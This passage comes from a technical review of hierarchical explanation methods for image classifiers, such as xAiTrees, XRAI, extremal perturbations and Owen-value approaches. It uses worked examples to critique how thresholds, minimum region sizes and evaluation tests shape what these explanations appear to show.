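Ms-IV has a simpler rule that comes closer to the stated aim. It hides large square patches, then smaller ones inside those that mattered, and gives each position in the image the sum of the scores of all the patches that covered it. *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* illustrates the idea with face verification, where a person first finds the face and then looks at the eyes, nose and mouth. Applied to the tree T, with the owner's face at 3, the rule would add the scores of the whole image, the face and the eyes. The dog's eyes would get 2 + 7 + 8 = 17 and the owner's 2 + 3 + 9 = 14, so under this rule the dog's eyes would rank higher because its face has the higher score. The rule has its own bias, because a region's total could never be lower than that of the region containing it, however little the smaller region mattered to the network.

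It is also doubtful whether an explanation should make this correction, because the occlusion scores measure how this network responds to this photograph. If hiding the owner's eyes changes the output for "dog" by 9, the network does respond to them, even if an ideal network would not. An explanation that played down the eyes would seem more plausible but would be less faithful to the network.

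## How do other methods produce explanations at several levels?

xAiTrees fixes its regions and their totals first, so only the threshold changes from one picture to the next. Other methods vary the share of the image that stays visible, or the size of the pieces that receive scores. Their pictures can look much like those of xAiTrees, but they don't always nest, and a viewer can't always read them as a single ranking.

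### Taking more area from one ranking

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) ranks regions by attribution and shows as many as fit within a chosen percentage of the image. It divides the image six times with a standard segmentation algorithm, at a different scale each time. It drops segments smaller than 20 pixels and widens the rest by 5 pixels to include their edges. The segments from all six divisions form one pool of candidates, which may include a bird's head, the whole bird, and the bird with its branch. Unlike the nodes of a segmentation tree, these segments can partly overlap.

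The attributions come from Integrated Gradients, run once from a black starting picture and once from a white one. If only the black one were used, black pixels would always get zero attribution, because the method multiplies by the difference between each pixel and the starting picture. In one of the paper's examples, using only the black one gives the centre of a black beetle no attribution, while the bright background gets a lot.

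XRAI then starts from an empty selection $M$ and repeatedly adds the segment $s$ with the highest gain:

$$g(s) = \frac{\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i}{\text{area}(s \setminus M)}$$

Here $A_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$, and $s \setminus M$ is the part of the segment not yet selected. The gain is therefore the average attribution of the new pixels. In a photograph of two goldfinches, the top 3% of the area shows one bird and the top 10% shows both.

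An invented version with four segments shows how the order arises.

| Segment | Pixels | Total attribution | Gain at the start | Gain once the head is selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of first bird | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | (selected) |
| Whole first bird | 400 | 120 | 0.30 | 70/300 = 0.23 |
| Second bird | 300 | 75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Leaf | 60 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The second bird enters before the rest of the first one, because the head accounted for much of the first bird's attribution.

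According to a footnote in the paper, its reported results use the union of $s$ and $M$ instead of the difference, although the difference can work better. Read literally, the union version averages over the candidate and everything already selected. After the head is selected, the leaf would score 62/160 = 0.39, the second bird 0.31 and the whole first bird 0.30. The leaf would enter next, despite having the lowest attribution per pixel, because it is so small that adding it barely lowers the average. So the order in which regions appear can depend on a detail of the formula that has nothing to do with the classifier.

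Kapishnikov and colleagues prefer regions partly because attributions for single pixels proved unreliable. They built an artificial function of two pixel values whose output drops sharply if either value moves away from 127. Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one pixel an attribution of zero, but the two attributions always added to 1.0. This is weaker support for regions than it may seem, because the two pixels were the entire input, and Integrated Gradients guarantees the sum only over an entire input, not over one segment of a photograph.

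The method keeps the sign of the evidence. In an example with a cat and a dog, adding the dog lowers the output for "cat" from 1.0 to 0.6, so the dog's region gets a negative total and ranks low. With an absolute occlusion score, that change of 0.4 would count as importance.

XRAI builds its selection by adding segments without removing any, so each picture contains all the more selective ones. Its "top 3%" is the 3% that ranks highest on the attribution map. XRAI doesn't test how the classifier responds when segments are hidden, so the classifier may or may not recognise a goldfinch from that 3%.

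### Searching again for each area

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the area first and then search for the best way to fill it. For a chosen share $a$ of the image, they look for the mask that keeps the class's logit as high as possible when everything outside it is blurred:

$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \text{area}(m) = a}{\arg\max}\ \Phi(m \otimes x)$$

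Here $x$ is the image, $m \otimes x$ is the image with everything outside the mask blurred, and $\Phi$ is the logit. The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains only smooth masks, because an unrestricted search tends to find odd patterns that exploit quirks of the network. Fixing the area removes a problem with a 2017 method by Fong and Vedaldi, which combined the logit, the area and the smoothness in one weighted sum. Different weights gave different masks, with no clear way to compare them.

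The search runs separately for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%. The smallest area that keeps the logit at or above a set level $\Phi_0$ is then

$$a^* = \min\{a : \Phi(m_a \otimes x) \ge \Phi_0\}$$

In the experiments, $\Phi_0$ is the logit of the unaltered photograph. For a picture of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the photograph and blurring the rest gives a higher logit than the whole photograph. This may be because something in the rest of the photograph lowered the score for "porcupine", or because the blurred surroundings happen to raise it. When the mask selects about 20%, blurring only the selected region lowers the logit roughly as much as blurring everything.

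These masks don't have to nest, because the best small selection may not be part of the best larger one. A dog's head might contain three patches that each cover 5% of the image.

| Visible patches | Area | Logit for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Nose | 5% | 4 |
| Either ear | 5% | 3 |
| Nose and one ear | 10% | 6 |
| Both ears | 10% | 7 |

When a method searches separately for each area, the best 5% of an image may be the nose and the best 10% the pair of ears, so the nose disappears when the area doubles. XRAI cannot produce this result because the region it chooses first stays in every later picture. Separate searches have the advantage that they can find two patches that are strong only together. However, a smaller mask may also fall outside a larger one because of how the searches run. Each starts with the whole image visible and follows gradients for 1,600 steps, so two searches can settle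 in different places even when the true best masks fit inside one another.

A patch that appears at 5% and vanishes at 10% has no single rank in importance, so one of the paper's captions is too strong when it describes larger masks as revealing more of the image "in order of decreasing importance". Many of the examples do fit this description, showing a banjo's fret board or an elephant's tusk at 5% and more of the object at 20%.

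Fong and colleagues also checked whether the logit rises with the area, for areas below $a^*$. It did in 98.45% of the validation images from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and they conclude that networks mostly accumulate evidence steadily. If the check used the six standard areas, it was easy to pass, because an image with an $a^*$ of 10%, for example, has only one smaller area and so nothing to compare. The result also concerns only logits, which could rise even if each mask covered a different part of the picture.

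For one benchmark the researchers needed a single ranking of pixels, so they added the masks for four areas and smoothed the sum. Thresholding that sum would give nested masks, but not the ones the search found.

*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) replaces the free-form mask with a closed curve, which it describes by a centre point and a radius that varies smoothly with direction. This takes only 13 numbers in the standard setting. The region is always in one piece and has no holes.

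Their search also differs in that it compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses internally to summarise an image. Keeping the region should leave the embedding close to the original, and blurring the region should move it far away. The objective does not include a class, so a photograph of a cat and a dog would get the same contour whichever label the viewer wanted explained.

By default, the search determines the region's area. To obtain several levels, Karimzadeh and colleagues set target areas from 10% to 70% and overlay the resulting curves. Unlike contour lines on a map, these curves can cross, because nothing in the objective prevents it. They then plot the probability of the class against the area. Keeping a larger region preserves the prediction better, and deleting a larger region damages it more. Almost any growing window would show some such trend, so the plot also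 includes randomly placed circles for comparison.

The evidence that the contours are faithful is weak. For DINO, a network trained without labels, the abstract reports positive faithfulness correlations. The main results give a correlation of 0.045, but the appendix gives −0.033 for the same network and images, with a 95% interval from −0.118 to 0.051. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the contours score 0.050, compared with 0.091 for the masks of Fong and colleagues.

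A single curve also works poorly for separate objects. If two cats are at opposite ends of a sofa, it must either leave out one cat or include much of the sofa. The method allows several curves at once, which often works, but the paper shows one photograph where four curves still fail to cover the objects.

### Refining the regions

A third group of methods changes the size of the regions. At a coarse level, a head is one region, and at a finer level, its ears and eyes each have their own score.

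*Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2022) produces explanations at several levels by adding a second stage to an ordinary attribution method. The second stage uses an auto-encoder, which consists of an encoder that turns an image into a list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them. A segmentation can be written as an auto-encoder with one number per segment, which controls how strongly that segment appears. The decoder then rebuilds the image by adding the segments together. The method first computes relevance for the classifier's input, then passes that relevance back through the decoder to the segments. With a hierarchical segmentation, this gives relevance for segments of several sizes.

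If the attribution method is Input×Gradient, for example, a segment's relevance is the sum of the relevance of its pixels, and so also of its parts. If a head segment consisted of only an ear with relevance +3 and a collar with −3, the two would cancel, and the head would look irrelevant until the viewer moved to the finer level.

Apicella and colleagues compute their segments without using the classifier. They warn of a "short-circuit" when the concepts in an explanation come from the network being explained. The same objection applies to the model-based trees in xAiTrees.

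DSEG-LIME, the method in *Beyond Pixels*, refines only the regions that look important. It works as follows:

1. A pretrained segmentation model outlines everything it can find, and the method discards outlines smaller than 500 pixels.
2. Outlines that lie mostly inside others become their children in a tree.
3. LIME gives a weight to each region directly below the root.
4. The method adds the children of the $k$ most important regions, where the user chooses $k$, and LIME fits the weights again.

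In a photograph of an airliner, the first round can pick out the aircraft and the second can score its parts, without also scoring pieces of the sky. But if a region contains one part that supports the class and another that opposes it, its weight in the first round may be close to zero. The method then never splits the region, so it doesn't score the two parts separately. The whole region remains in the second fit and could gain weight there.

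The main experiments in *Beyond Pixels* stop at the first round, so they test the segmentation model but not the refinement. In tests with standard LIME on 100 images, removing the regions highlighted using this model changed the predicted class in 72 cases, compared with 33 to 44 for four conventional segmentation algorithms. Part of that gap may be due to the model's larger highlighted regions, which covered 17% of the image on average, compared with 12 to 15% for the other algorithms.

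### Sharing credit down a tree

LIME's weights come from a fitted approximation. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, instead average a region's effect over every order in which the regions could be revealed. This handles the two-cat case, where hiding either cat alone changes little. But an exact calculation for 50 regions generally has to consider $2^{50}$ combinations, about 1.1 quadrillion.

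Owen values cut the number down with a tree. While one branch is being divided, every other branch is either wholly visible or wholly hidden. Rashid and colleagues, whose method is called ShapBPT, write the rule for a tree with two-way splits as

$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\, T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,\, T_1)$$

where $Q$ is what is already visible, $T$ is the region to divide, $T_1$ is the half that contains pixel $i$, and $T_2$ is the other half. When a region can't be divided further, its pixels share equally the change in output that comes from revealing it.

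Suppose the left half of an image contains a cat and a cushion, and the right half contains a second cat and a window. Compared with hiding everything, showing one cat raises the classifier's output for "cat" by 6, and showing both raises it by 8 in total. The cushion adds 1 and the window subtracts 1. The left cat's credit is the average of four gains.

| Already visible | Output before | Output with the left cat | Gain |
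|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Cushion | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Right cat, window | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Cushion, right cat, window | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The left cat gets a credit of 4. The same rule gives the right cat 4, the cushion 1 and the window −1. These credits add up to 8, the output for the intact image. Occlusion would give each cat only 2.

The rule skips combinations such as the left cat with the window alone, which can change the scores. Suppose the cushion is a third cat, the window has no effect, and any one cat is enough for an output of 6. Full Shapley values give each cat 2. The Owen rule gives the two cats on the left 1.5 each and the cat on the right 3. All three cats have the same effect on the classifier's output, so their scores differ only because of how the regions are grouped into branches.

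Refinement can also change which regions look important. In the first example, the left half is worth 5 and the right half 3, so a coarse picture of the better half shows the left cat and its cushion. At the finer level, the top two regions are the two cats, so the picture regains the right cat and loses the cushion. The finer picture therefore doesn't fit inside the coarse one, even though each finer region lies inside a coarser region.

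Even with these savings, the cost grows by a factor of about four with each level. The recurrence in the technical appendix of Rashid and colleagues gives 10 runs of the classifier for a balanced tree of depth 2, 682 for depth 5 and 2,730 for depth 6, not counting the intact and fully hidden images. A budget of 1,000 runs could therefore fully divide an image into only 32 regions. ShapBPT instead spends its budget selectively. According to the main text, it always splits the region with the largest total credit next, at two runs per split. Evidence against the class would then tend to stay in large, unrefined blocks. (The printed pseudo-code orders the regions by a weight that halves at every split, which would divide the tree level by level. Anyone who reimplements the method should check the released program.)

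ShapBPT uses a binary partition tree built from the image's colours, whereas the widely used SHAP program cuts the image into ever smaller rectangles. Rashid and colleagues compared the two, along with LIME and several gradient methods, in seven experiments on between 274 and 621 images each. ShapBPT had the best average results, and it beat most of the other methods with only 100 runs. However, on 574 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, the rectangles did slightly better than ShapBPT when the test revealed the highest-credit pixels first, and worse when it removed them first.

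On 100 images, dropping the colour term from the merging rule reduced the best overlap with the labelled object by 24.4%, while dropping the perimeter term reduced it by 3.8%. But overlap with an object that people have outlined is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness, and a tree that follows visible edges has an advantage on it.

The same bias affects a test that the researchers call "fully unbiased", which replaces the network with an ideal model whose output is the share of the labelled object left visible. On this model, the rectangles needed a much larger budget to match ShapBPT, which is good evidence that the tree finds outlined objects quickly. The advantage could shrink with a real network, which may rely on half an object or on the background.

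*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) builds a tree of image segments based partly on the classifier's scores. Edge detection produces the smallest segments. The method then runs the classifier on each segment in isolation and merges neighbours with similar scores, usually reaching the whole image in four or five levels.

They want the levels to be consistent, meaning that if the classifier recognises a class in a segment, it should also recognise it in the larger segment that contains it. They offer a proof that their merging rule ensures this, but the proof relies on the score of a merged segment being the average of its parts' scores, which isn't how neural networks work. For example, each wheel of a bicycle might score highly for "unicycle" on its own, while the two together score highly for "bicycle" and poorly for "unicycle". The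 rule may still encourage consistency, but I don't think the proof establishes it.

On ImageNet photographs, O-Shap had the best average overlap with labelled objects, at 0.34 against 0.28 for standard SHAP. It did worse on agreement with bounding boxes, the rectangles that people draw around objects, at 0.47 against 0.61. Zhou and colleagues illustrate how a tree reduces computation with 50 features arranged as 2 × 5 × 5, which need 4,096 evaluations. Their formula gives about 13 trillion evaluations for the single pixels of a 224-by-224 image in five balanced levels, so the reported time of 2.5 seconds per image presumably depends on stopping at segments or on some other shortcut.

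### Comparing the kinds of level

The table compares these methods with xAiTrees. "Return" means that a region missing from one picture can appear in a more selective or more finely divided picture.

| Method | What changes between levels | Do the pictures nest? | Can a region return? | Cost in model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAiTrees | Threshold on the summed scores | Yes | No | One per region above the minimum size |
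| XRAI | Area taken from one ranking | Yes | No | Gradient passes for two attribution maps; none for the ranking |
| Extremal perturbations | Area, with a new search each time | Not necessarily | Yes | 1,600 search steps per area |
| Extremal Contours | Target area, with a new search each time | Not necessarily | Yes | About 1,000 search steps per contour, with two altered images in each |
| Apicella and colleagues | Size of the segments | Not necessarily | Yes | Those of the attribution method; no hiding of regions |
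| DSEG-LIME | Depth to which important regions are split | Not necessarily | Yes as a whole, but its parts stay unscored unless it ranks in the top $k$ | 256 per round |
| ShapBPT | Number of splits the budget allows | Not necessarily | Yes, if a larger budget splits it | Set in advance: 100, 500 or 1,000 in the tests |
| O-Shap | Depth in the tree of merged segments | Not necessarily | Yes | One per segment at each merging level, plus the Owen combinations |

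## What changes when the importance threshold or the minimum region size is raised?

If a viewer raises the importance threshold too far, lowering it again recovers the regions that disappeared. But xAiTrees never scores regions smaller than the minimum region size, so changing the threshold cannot recover them.

### The dishwasher and the hamper

In the 2024 version of their paper, Rodrigues and colleagues show layered pictures for photographs of cats and dogs that networks trained on ImageNet labeled as something else. They drew the regions with the watershed by area on visible edges, scored them by plain occlusion, and set the minimum region size at 500 pixels.

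In the "dishwasher" photograph, the sink drops out before the cat's dish. In a photograph that a network labelled "hamper", the laundry hamper has the highest importance. The cat also appears at first but drops out at level 0.75.

These pictures show the order of the totals but not how large the differences are. The cat's total lies between level 0.75 and the level before it, while the hamper's could be anywhere above 0.75.

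Rodrigues and colleagues suggest, based on the dishwasher pictures, that the model focused first on the sink and then on the dish, although the two pictures differ only in the threshold. They add that this kind of analysis can help people understand the reasoning behind a prediction.

When the paper compares xAiTrees with other methods, it describes the explanation of the same photograph differently, saying that it focuses solely on the sink and disregards the cat. Both descriptions can be accurate, because they may refer to different thresholds. But an engineer who saw only the sink might check whether the training photographs of dishwashers were taken in kitchens with sinks, while one who saw only the dish might check those photographs for crockery.

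### Choosing where to stop

Rodrigues and colleagues list the choice of the final threshold among their method's limitations, and say that it depends on experimentation. Someone trying several thresholds can easily stop at the picture that looks most sensible. Suppose a network has learned to treat cushions as a sign of "cat", and its layered explanation shows the cat and cushion together at one level and only the cushion at the next. A person who expects the network to recognise cats may stop at the first picture and assume the cushion is there only because the region's border is slightly imprecise.

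A rule fixed in advance avoids this. Rodrigues and colleagues used one in their numerical tests, hiding whatever had the 25% highest scores. Their results therefore describe that cut-off and don't show how well a threshold chosen later by eye would work.

The meaning of a level such as 0.75 is also not entirely clear, because the paper describes selecting regions by "percentage of importance" without defining what the percentage is of. For example, four regions might have totals of 10, 9, 8 and 2. If 0.75 means three quarters of the highest total, the threshold is 7.5 and three regions pass. If it means the top quarter of the regions, only one passes.

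On either reading, the scale is relative to the image, so level 0.75 in one photograph isn't comparable with level 0.75 in another. A relative scale also means that the last picture always shows the highest-scoring region, even if hiding that region would barely change the classifier's output.

Evenly spaced levels can also miss part of the regions' order. A region disappears only when the threshold passes its total. If the totals are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95 of the maximum and the levels are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, the two weaker regions both disappear at 0.75, and the viewer can't tell which of them scored higher. Printing the totals beside the pictures would fix this without further computation.

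### How much of the image is 500 pixels?

Rodrigues and colleagues tried four minimum region sizes on each of two collections. Cat vs. Dog contains ordinary photographs, and CIFAR-10 contains tiny images in ten classes.

| Collection | Image size | Minimum sizes in pixels | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat vs. Dog | 224 × 224 | 200, 300, 400, 500 | 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.8%, 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 4, 16, 32, 64 | 0.4%, 1.6%, 3.1%, 6.25% |

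Both ranges of minimum region size start at the same share, but the largest share on CIFAR-10 is about six times the largest on Cat vs. Dog.

A square region that just meets a minimum of 500 pixels is about 22 pixels wide. The minimum ignores shape, so a fence wire 2 pixels wide and 200 long is too small at 400 pixels, even though it crosses almost the whole image. Pixels are counted in the reduced copy that the network receives. A logo of 150 by 150 pixels in a photograph of 3,000 by 3,000 shrinks to about 11 by 11, or roughly 125 pixels, which is below every minimum in the Cat vs. Dog tests.

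At this image size, a 500-pixel minimum means that the region containing the dish in the dishwasher photograph must cover at least 1% of the picture. The method therefore could not have shown whether the network responded to the whole dish or to a detail, such as a shiny rim.

### Raising the minimum on photographs of cats and dogs

The 2024 version reports the exclusion test at all four sizes. The table gives the percentage of Cat vs. Dog photographs for which VGG-16 changed its prediction when the regions selected using occlusion scores were hidden.

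| Tree and source of edge weights | 200 pixels | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary partition tree, Guided Backpropagation | 63 | 61 | 54 | 49 |
| Binary partition tree, visible edges | 51 | 50 | 47 | 45 |
| Binary partition tree, Integrated Gradients | 33 | 23 | 15 | 12 |
| Watershed by area, Integrated Gradients | 42 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Watershed by area, visible edges | 30 | 30 | 30 | 31 |

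Most of the fall in the third row must come from how the binary partition tree groups the pixels of the attribution map, because the fourth row uses the same network, photographs and map, and it stays flat. The third row therefore doesn't show that VGG-16 relies on details smaller than 500 pixels.

The likely cause is the order in which regions merge. The watershed by area absorbs small valleys first, so graininess in the map disappears early and the tree has many regions well above the minimum size. The binary partition tree merges the most similar neighbours first. On a noisy map, a pixel that differs sharply from its surroundings can stay separate until late, so the tree may consist largely of small fragments and one big region that gradually absorbs them. A size limit then removes the fragments and leaves few useful candidates.

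Other results from the same tests fit this account and suggest that the method often selected almost nothing at the higher minimum. With the binary partition tree and Integrated Gradients, hiding the selected regions lowered the output for the original class, whether or not the prediction changed, in 56% of photographs at a minimum of 200 pixels but only 18% at 500 pixels. In the inclusion test, where only the selected regions stay visible, the share of photographs that lost their label rose from 18% to 38%. On ResNet18 it rose from 40% to 49%, about what one would expect from a blank picture when there are two classes.

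For this combination with a minimum region size of 500 pixels, the average effect per hidden pixel is 0.0026, more than eight times that of the watershed on the same map, and the standard deviation is 0.032. If every mask covered at least 500 pixels, a standard deviation that large would require output changes of around 16 in a typical photograph, which is hard to reconcile with an output that usually didn't fall at all. Some masks were probably much smaller than the minimum. This could happen if the program gave each pixel the total of the smallest region containing it, because the mask might then be only the thin strip between one large region and a slightly smaller one inside it.

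The fall with Guided Backpropagation looks different, because hiding the selected regions still lowered the output in 85% of photographs with a 500-pixel minimum. The selections were therefore rarely empty, and the regions between 200 and 500 pixels may well have carried evidence that decided the label. On ResNet18 the same combination fell from 55% to 38%, while the binary partition tree on visible edges stayed at 41% throughout. The loss depends on the combination of tree, map and network.

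CIFAR-10 shows a similar contrast over a smaller change in minimum region size. With the binary partition tree and Integrated Gradients, VGG-16's prediction changed in 37% of images instead of 50% when the minimum rose from 4 to 16 pixels. With the watershed by area, the figures were 39% and 40%.

Raising the minimum had an effect even where the rows are flat. For the watershed by area on visible edges, the combination behind the dishwasher pictures, the average effect per hidden pixel fell by 42% when the minimum rose from 200 to 500 pixels, probably because the masks covered more of the picture for the same number of class changes. The inclusion test improved over the same range, from 22% of photographs losing their label to 17%, but showing more of a photograph makes it easier to keep the label. The larger minimum therefore seems to have made the regions somewhat more complete but less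 precisely located.

### When both settings change

In a hypothetical example of this interaction, a network labels a kitchen photograph "dishwasher" mainly because of a small watermark over a tiled wall. A supplier of dishwasher photographs may have stamped this watermark on its pictures.

| Region | Pixels | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 150 | 1.0 |
| Dish | 900 | 0.9 |
| Basin | 6,000 | 0.6 |
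| Cat | 12,000 | 0.3 |
| Wall, including the watermark | 20,000 | 0.2 |

The wall scores only 0.2 because hiding it removes the watermark, lowering the output by 1.0, but also removes tiles that counted against "dishwasher", raising the output by 0.8.

The next table shows which regions remain at different settings. To keep the example simple, the threshold applies directly to the occlusion scores.

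| Minimum size | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cat, basin, dish, watermark | Basin, dish, watermark | Dish, watermark | Watermark |
| 200 | Cat, basin, dish | Basin, dish | Dish | Nothing |
| 1,000 | Cat, basin | Basin | Nothing | Nothing |
| 7,000 | Cat | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

With a minimum of 200 pixels, the pictures narrow from the cat, basin and dish to the dish alone, much as the published ones do. A viewer would wrongly conclude that the dish matters most to the network. With a minimum of 1,000, the dish disappears too, and the series ends with the basin. With a minimum of 7,000, it ends with the cat, which has less effect on the output than the watermark, the dish or the basin.

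Readers cannot tell from any of these series that a stronger region is missing. The empty cells would at least warn them that no remaining candidate scores 0.95 or higher. A relative threshold removes that warning if the final level always shows the highest-scoring candidate. The last picture then contains the dish, the basin or the cat, and each looks equally conclusive.

The evidence in a small region may also be attributed to a larger one. Even if the tiles had no influence on the output, hiding the wall would lower the output by 1.0, and the wall would be the last region left. The picture would then include the right pixels along with almost 20,000 irrelevant ones, and a viewer would probably blame the tiles. Lowering the minimum to 150 would fix the problem in this example, because the watermark could then receive its own score.

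Raising the minimum region size can reorder the remaining regions. xAiTrees applies its threshold to sums along the tree T', and removing one region changes T'. In the earlier example with seven regions, A1 had the highest occlusion score, 9. Suppose A1 is the only region below the new minimum. The peaks are now B1, with a score of 6, and A, with a score of 5. Their groups meet when the threshold reaches R, at 2, so A has a persistence of 5 − 2 = 3. B1 lasts until the lowest score, 1, so it has a persistence of 6 − 1 = 5.

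| Region | Occlusion score | Total with A1 in the tree | Total without A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9 | 40 | (removed) |
| A | 5 | 32 | 16 |
| B1 | 6 | 24 | 20 |
| A2 | 4 | 24 | 13 |
| B | 3 | 20 | 15 |
| R | 2 | 16 | 10 |
| B2 | 1 | 8 | 5 |

With A1 in the tree, A ranks second, above B1, largely because it shares a branch with A1. When a higher minimum region size removes A1, B1 ranks above A, although neither region's occlusion score has changed. The last picture therefore moves from A1 to B1, in a separate part of the image, rather than to A, the next larger region around A1.

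### What a size limit is for

The most practical reason to set a minimum region size is to save computing time. Raising the minimum from 200 to 500 pixels roughly halves the number of regions to score in a perfectly balanced tree, but it removes only 300 of almost 50,000 regions in a tree where each merge adds one pixel.

Limits can also reduce noise. *Beyond Pixels* reports that LIME becomes unstable when an image has many segments, and can give contradictory explanations for the same example. LIME estimates a weight for each segment, so if it runs 256 random trials on an image with 300 segments, it has fewer results than weights to estimate. The size limit in DSEG-LIME keeps the number of segments down, and the method then assigns any uncovered area to the nearest remaining segment. A watermark in such an area would share a weight with whatever was beside it.

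xAiTrees doesn't have LIME's problem with random trials, since it hides each region by itself. Running it twice with the same settings should give the same scores. Its small regions are unreliable for other reasons. Some follow the graininess of an attribution map, and all of them gain an artificial border when the program hides them. A square of 10 by 10 pixels has 40 pixel edges around an area of 100, while a square of 50 by 50 has 200 around an area of 2,500. Relative to its area, the small patch therefore has five times as much border, and more of its score may be a reaction to the fill.

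The results for CaOC, the score based on changes of rank, give some support to the idea that a minimum region size filters out noise. With the watershed by area and Integrated Gradients, VGG-16 changed its prediction in 23% of Cat vs. Dog photographs at a minimum of 200 pixels and in 29% at 500. Since CaOC can reward tiny changes in output, excluding small regions would favor those with a larger effect. But the effect per hidden pixel fell by 44% over the same range, so much of the gain may come from hiding a larger area.

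### Evidence that falls below the limit

Lowering the minimum region size can recover a small mark that forms a single compact patch, because only its size excludes it. Scattered evidence is harder to recover. Suppose a network recognises a breed of dog from ten dark spots of 60 pixels each. Together they cover 600 pixels, more than the 500-pixel minimum, but each spot is too small on its own. The smallest region that contains all ten may be most of the dog. Lowering the minimum to 50 pixels would let each spot have its own score, but the scores might all be low, because hiding one spot leaves the other nine visible.

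Explanations can still show fine texture when the minimum region size is large. A network labelled one of the misclassified photographs that Rodrigues and colleagues examined "fence", and the explanation highlighted the fence's diamond pattern despite the minimum of 500 pixels. The wires of a fence touch one another, so a tree can join many small diamonds into one large region. But a large region can't separate the pattern from its other properties. If hiding a patch of fur lowers the output for "cat", the network may have used the direction of the hairs, the colour of the coat or the outline of the patch. Scoring smaller pieces might help to distinguish the outline from the interior, but the minimum size prevents this.

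How much a given minimum region size hides also depends on the network. *I Am Big, You Are Little* (2025) compares the smallest sets of pixels that are enough for various networks to keep their classification. In its seashell example, ResNet152 needed very few pixels, and they came from a completely different part of the image than those the other networks used. Across many images, the size and position of these sets differed between network designs. Such a set need not form one region of a segmentation tree, but where it does, a minimum that suits one network could exclude the decisive region for another. Two networks that rely on different evidence could then produce similar layered pictures.

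*I Am Big, You Are Little* also found that misclassified images tend to have larger minimal sets than correctly classified ones. If that holds for the networks Rodrigues and colleagues used, a 500-pixel minimum may hide less in misclassified photographs, like the dishwasher and the hamper, than in correctly classified ones.

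## Do the selected regions matter to the model?

A threshold only sorts regions by their totals, so the last region in a layered explanation could barely affect the label. Rodrigues and colleagues checked their selections with the exclusion and inclusion tests. In the 2024 version of their paper, the best configuration of xAiTrees beat LIME by a wide margin on both. But the tests let each method hide a different amount of the picture, which probably explains much of the margin.

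### The main results

The tests used 512 photographs from Cat vs. Dog and 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, with a VGG-16 and a ResNet18 trained on each dataset. The four networks' accuracy on unseen images ranged from 92.5% on CIFAR-10 to 98.6% on Cat vs. Dog. For each image, the researchers hid the parts with scores in the top 25% and recorded whether the predicted class changed. The 25% rule did not apply to LIME, which returns a ready-made selection of regions.

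There were three other baselines. Occlusion slides a small square window across the picture and records the effect of hiding each position. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer, using gradients to weight each part of that layer. Ms-IV is the researchers' own earlier method.

The table gives the exclusion results on Cat vs. Dog as percentages of photographs. The xAiTrees rows use the plain occlusion score, with a minimum region size of 500 pixels for the watershed and 200 for the binary partition tree.

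| Method | VGG-16: class changed | VGG-16: class kept, output lower | ResNet18: class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 5 | 93 | 6 |
| Grad-CAM | 7 | 82 | 13 |
| LIME | 7 | 83 | 7 |
| Ms-IV | 6 | 76 | 7 |
| xAiTrees, watershed by area, visible edges | 31 | 63 | 35 |
| xAiTrees, watershed by area, Integrated Gradients | 43 | 54 | 32 |
| xAiTrees, binary partition tree, visible edges | 51 | 44 | 41 |
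| xAiTrees, binary partition tree, Guided Backpropagation | 63 | 35 | 55 |

In the inclusion test on VGG-16, the configuration in the last row lost the label in 4% of photographs, compared with 16% for LIME. With 512 photographs, the sampling error on the 63% is about four points either way, which is far too small to explain a lead of 56 points.

Removing the selected regions changed the class of 63% of the photographs, and 96% kept their class when only those regions remained. The regions were therefore both necessary and sufficient in at least 59% of the photographs. For LIME, that share is at most 7%.

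The dishwasher and hamper pictures come from a different configuration, the watershed by area on visible edges. It changed the class in 31% of photographs and lost the label in 17%, so its regions passed both tests in between 14% and 31% of cases. On the inclusion test it did slightly worse than LIME. Those two labels also came from networks trained on ImageNet, and the tests didn't include any ImageNet networks.

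Rodrigues and colleagues say they chose the binary partition tree configurations for the main comparison because they performed best. Five sources of edge weights, three trees, two scores and four minimum sizes make 120 configurations, while each baseline ran with a single setting. On VGG-16, the 120 results range from 7% to 64% in the exclusion test and from 4% to 50% in the inclusion test. Every configuration at least matched LIME on exclusion, but only 12 beat it on inclusion, and all 12 use the binary partition tree. Picking the best of 120 can't account for the whole lead over LIME, but someone who picks a configuration for other reasons, such as tidy regions, shouldn't expect 63% on exclusion or 4% on inclusion.

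On CIFAR-10, some configurations did worse than other methods. With VGG-16, the four configurations that use CaOC in the main comparison changed the class in 8% to 13% of images, compared with 19% for Ms-IV and 31% for LIME.

### How much of the picture did each method hide?

The top 25% of scores can cover more or less than 25% of the area. All the pixels in a region share one score, so a small change in the cut-off can add a large region. If "the 25% highest" means everything within a quarter of the top score, the area also depends on how a method spreads its scores. That cut-off would hide only a small spot if the map has one sharp peak, but nearly the whole image if the map is flat.

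In tests on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, hiding the regions Grad-CAM selected changed the class in 47% of images, more than any configuration of xAiTrees did. Rodrigues and colleagues explain that these regions covered almost the entire image in most cases. They are right to discount the result, but the same objection applies, to a lesser degree, to any method that hides more of the image than the others.

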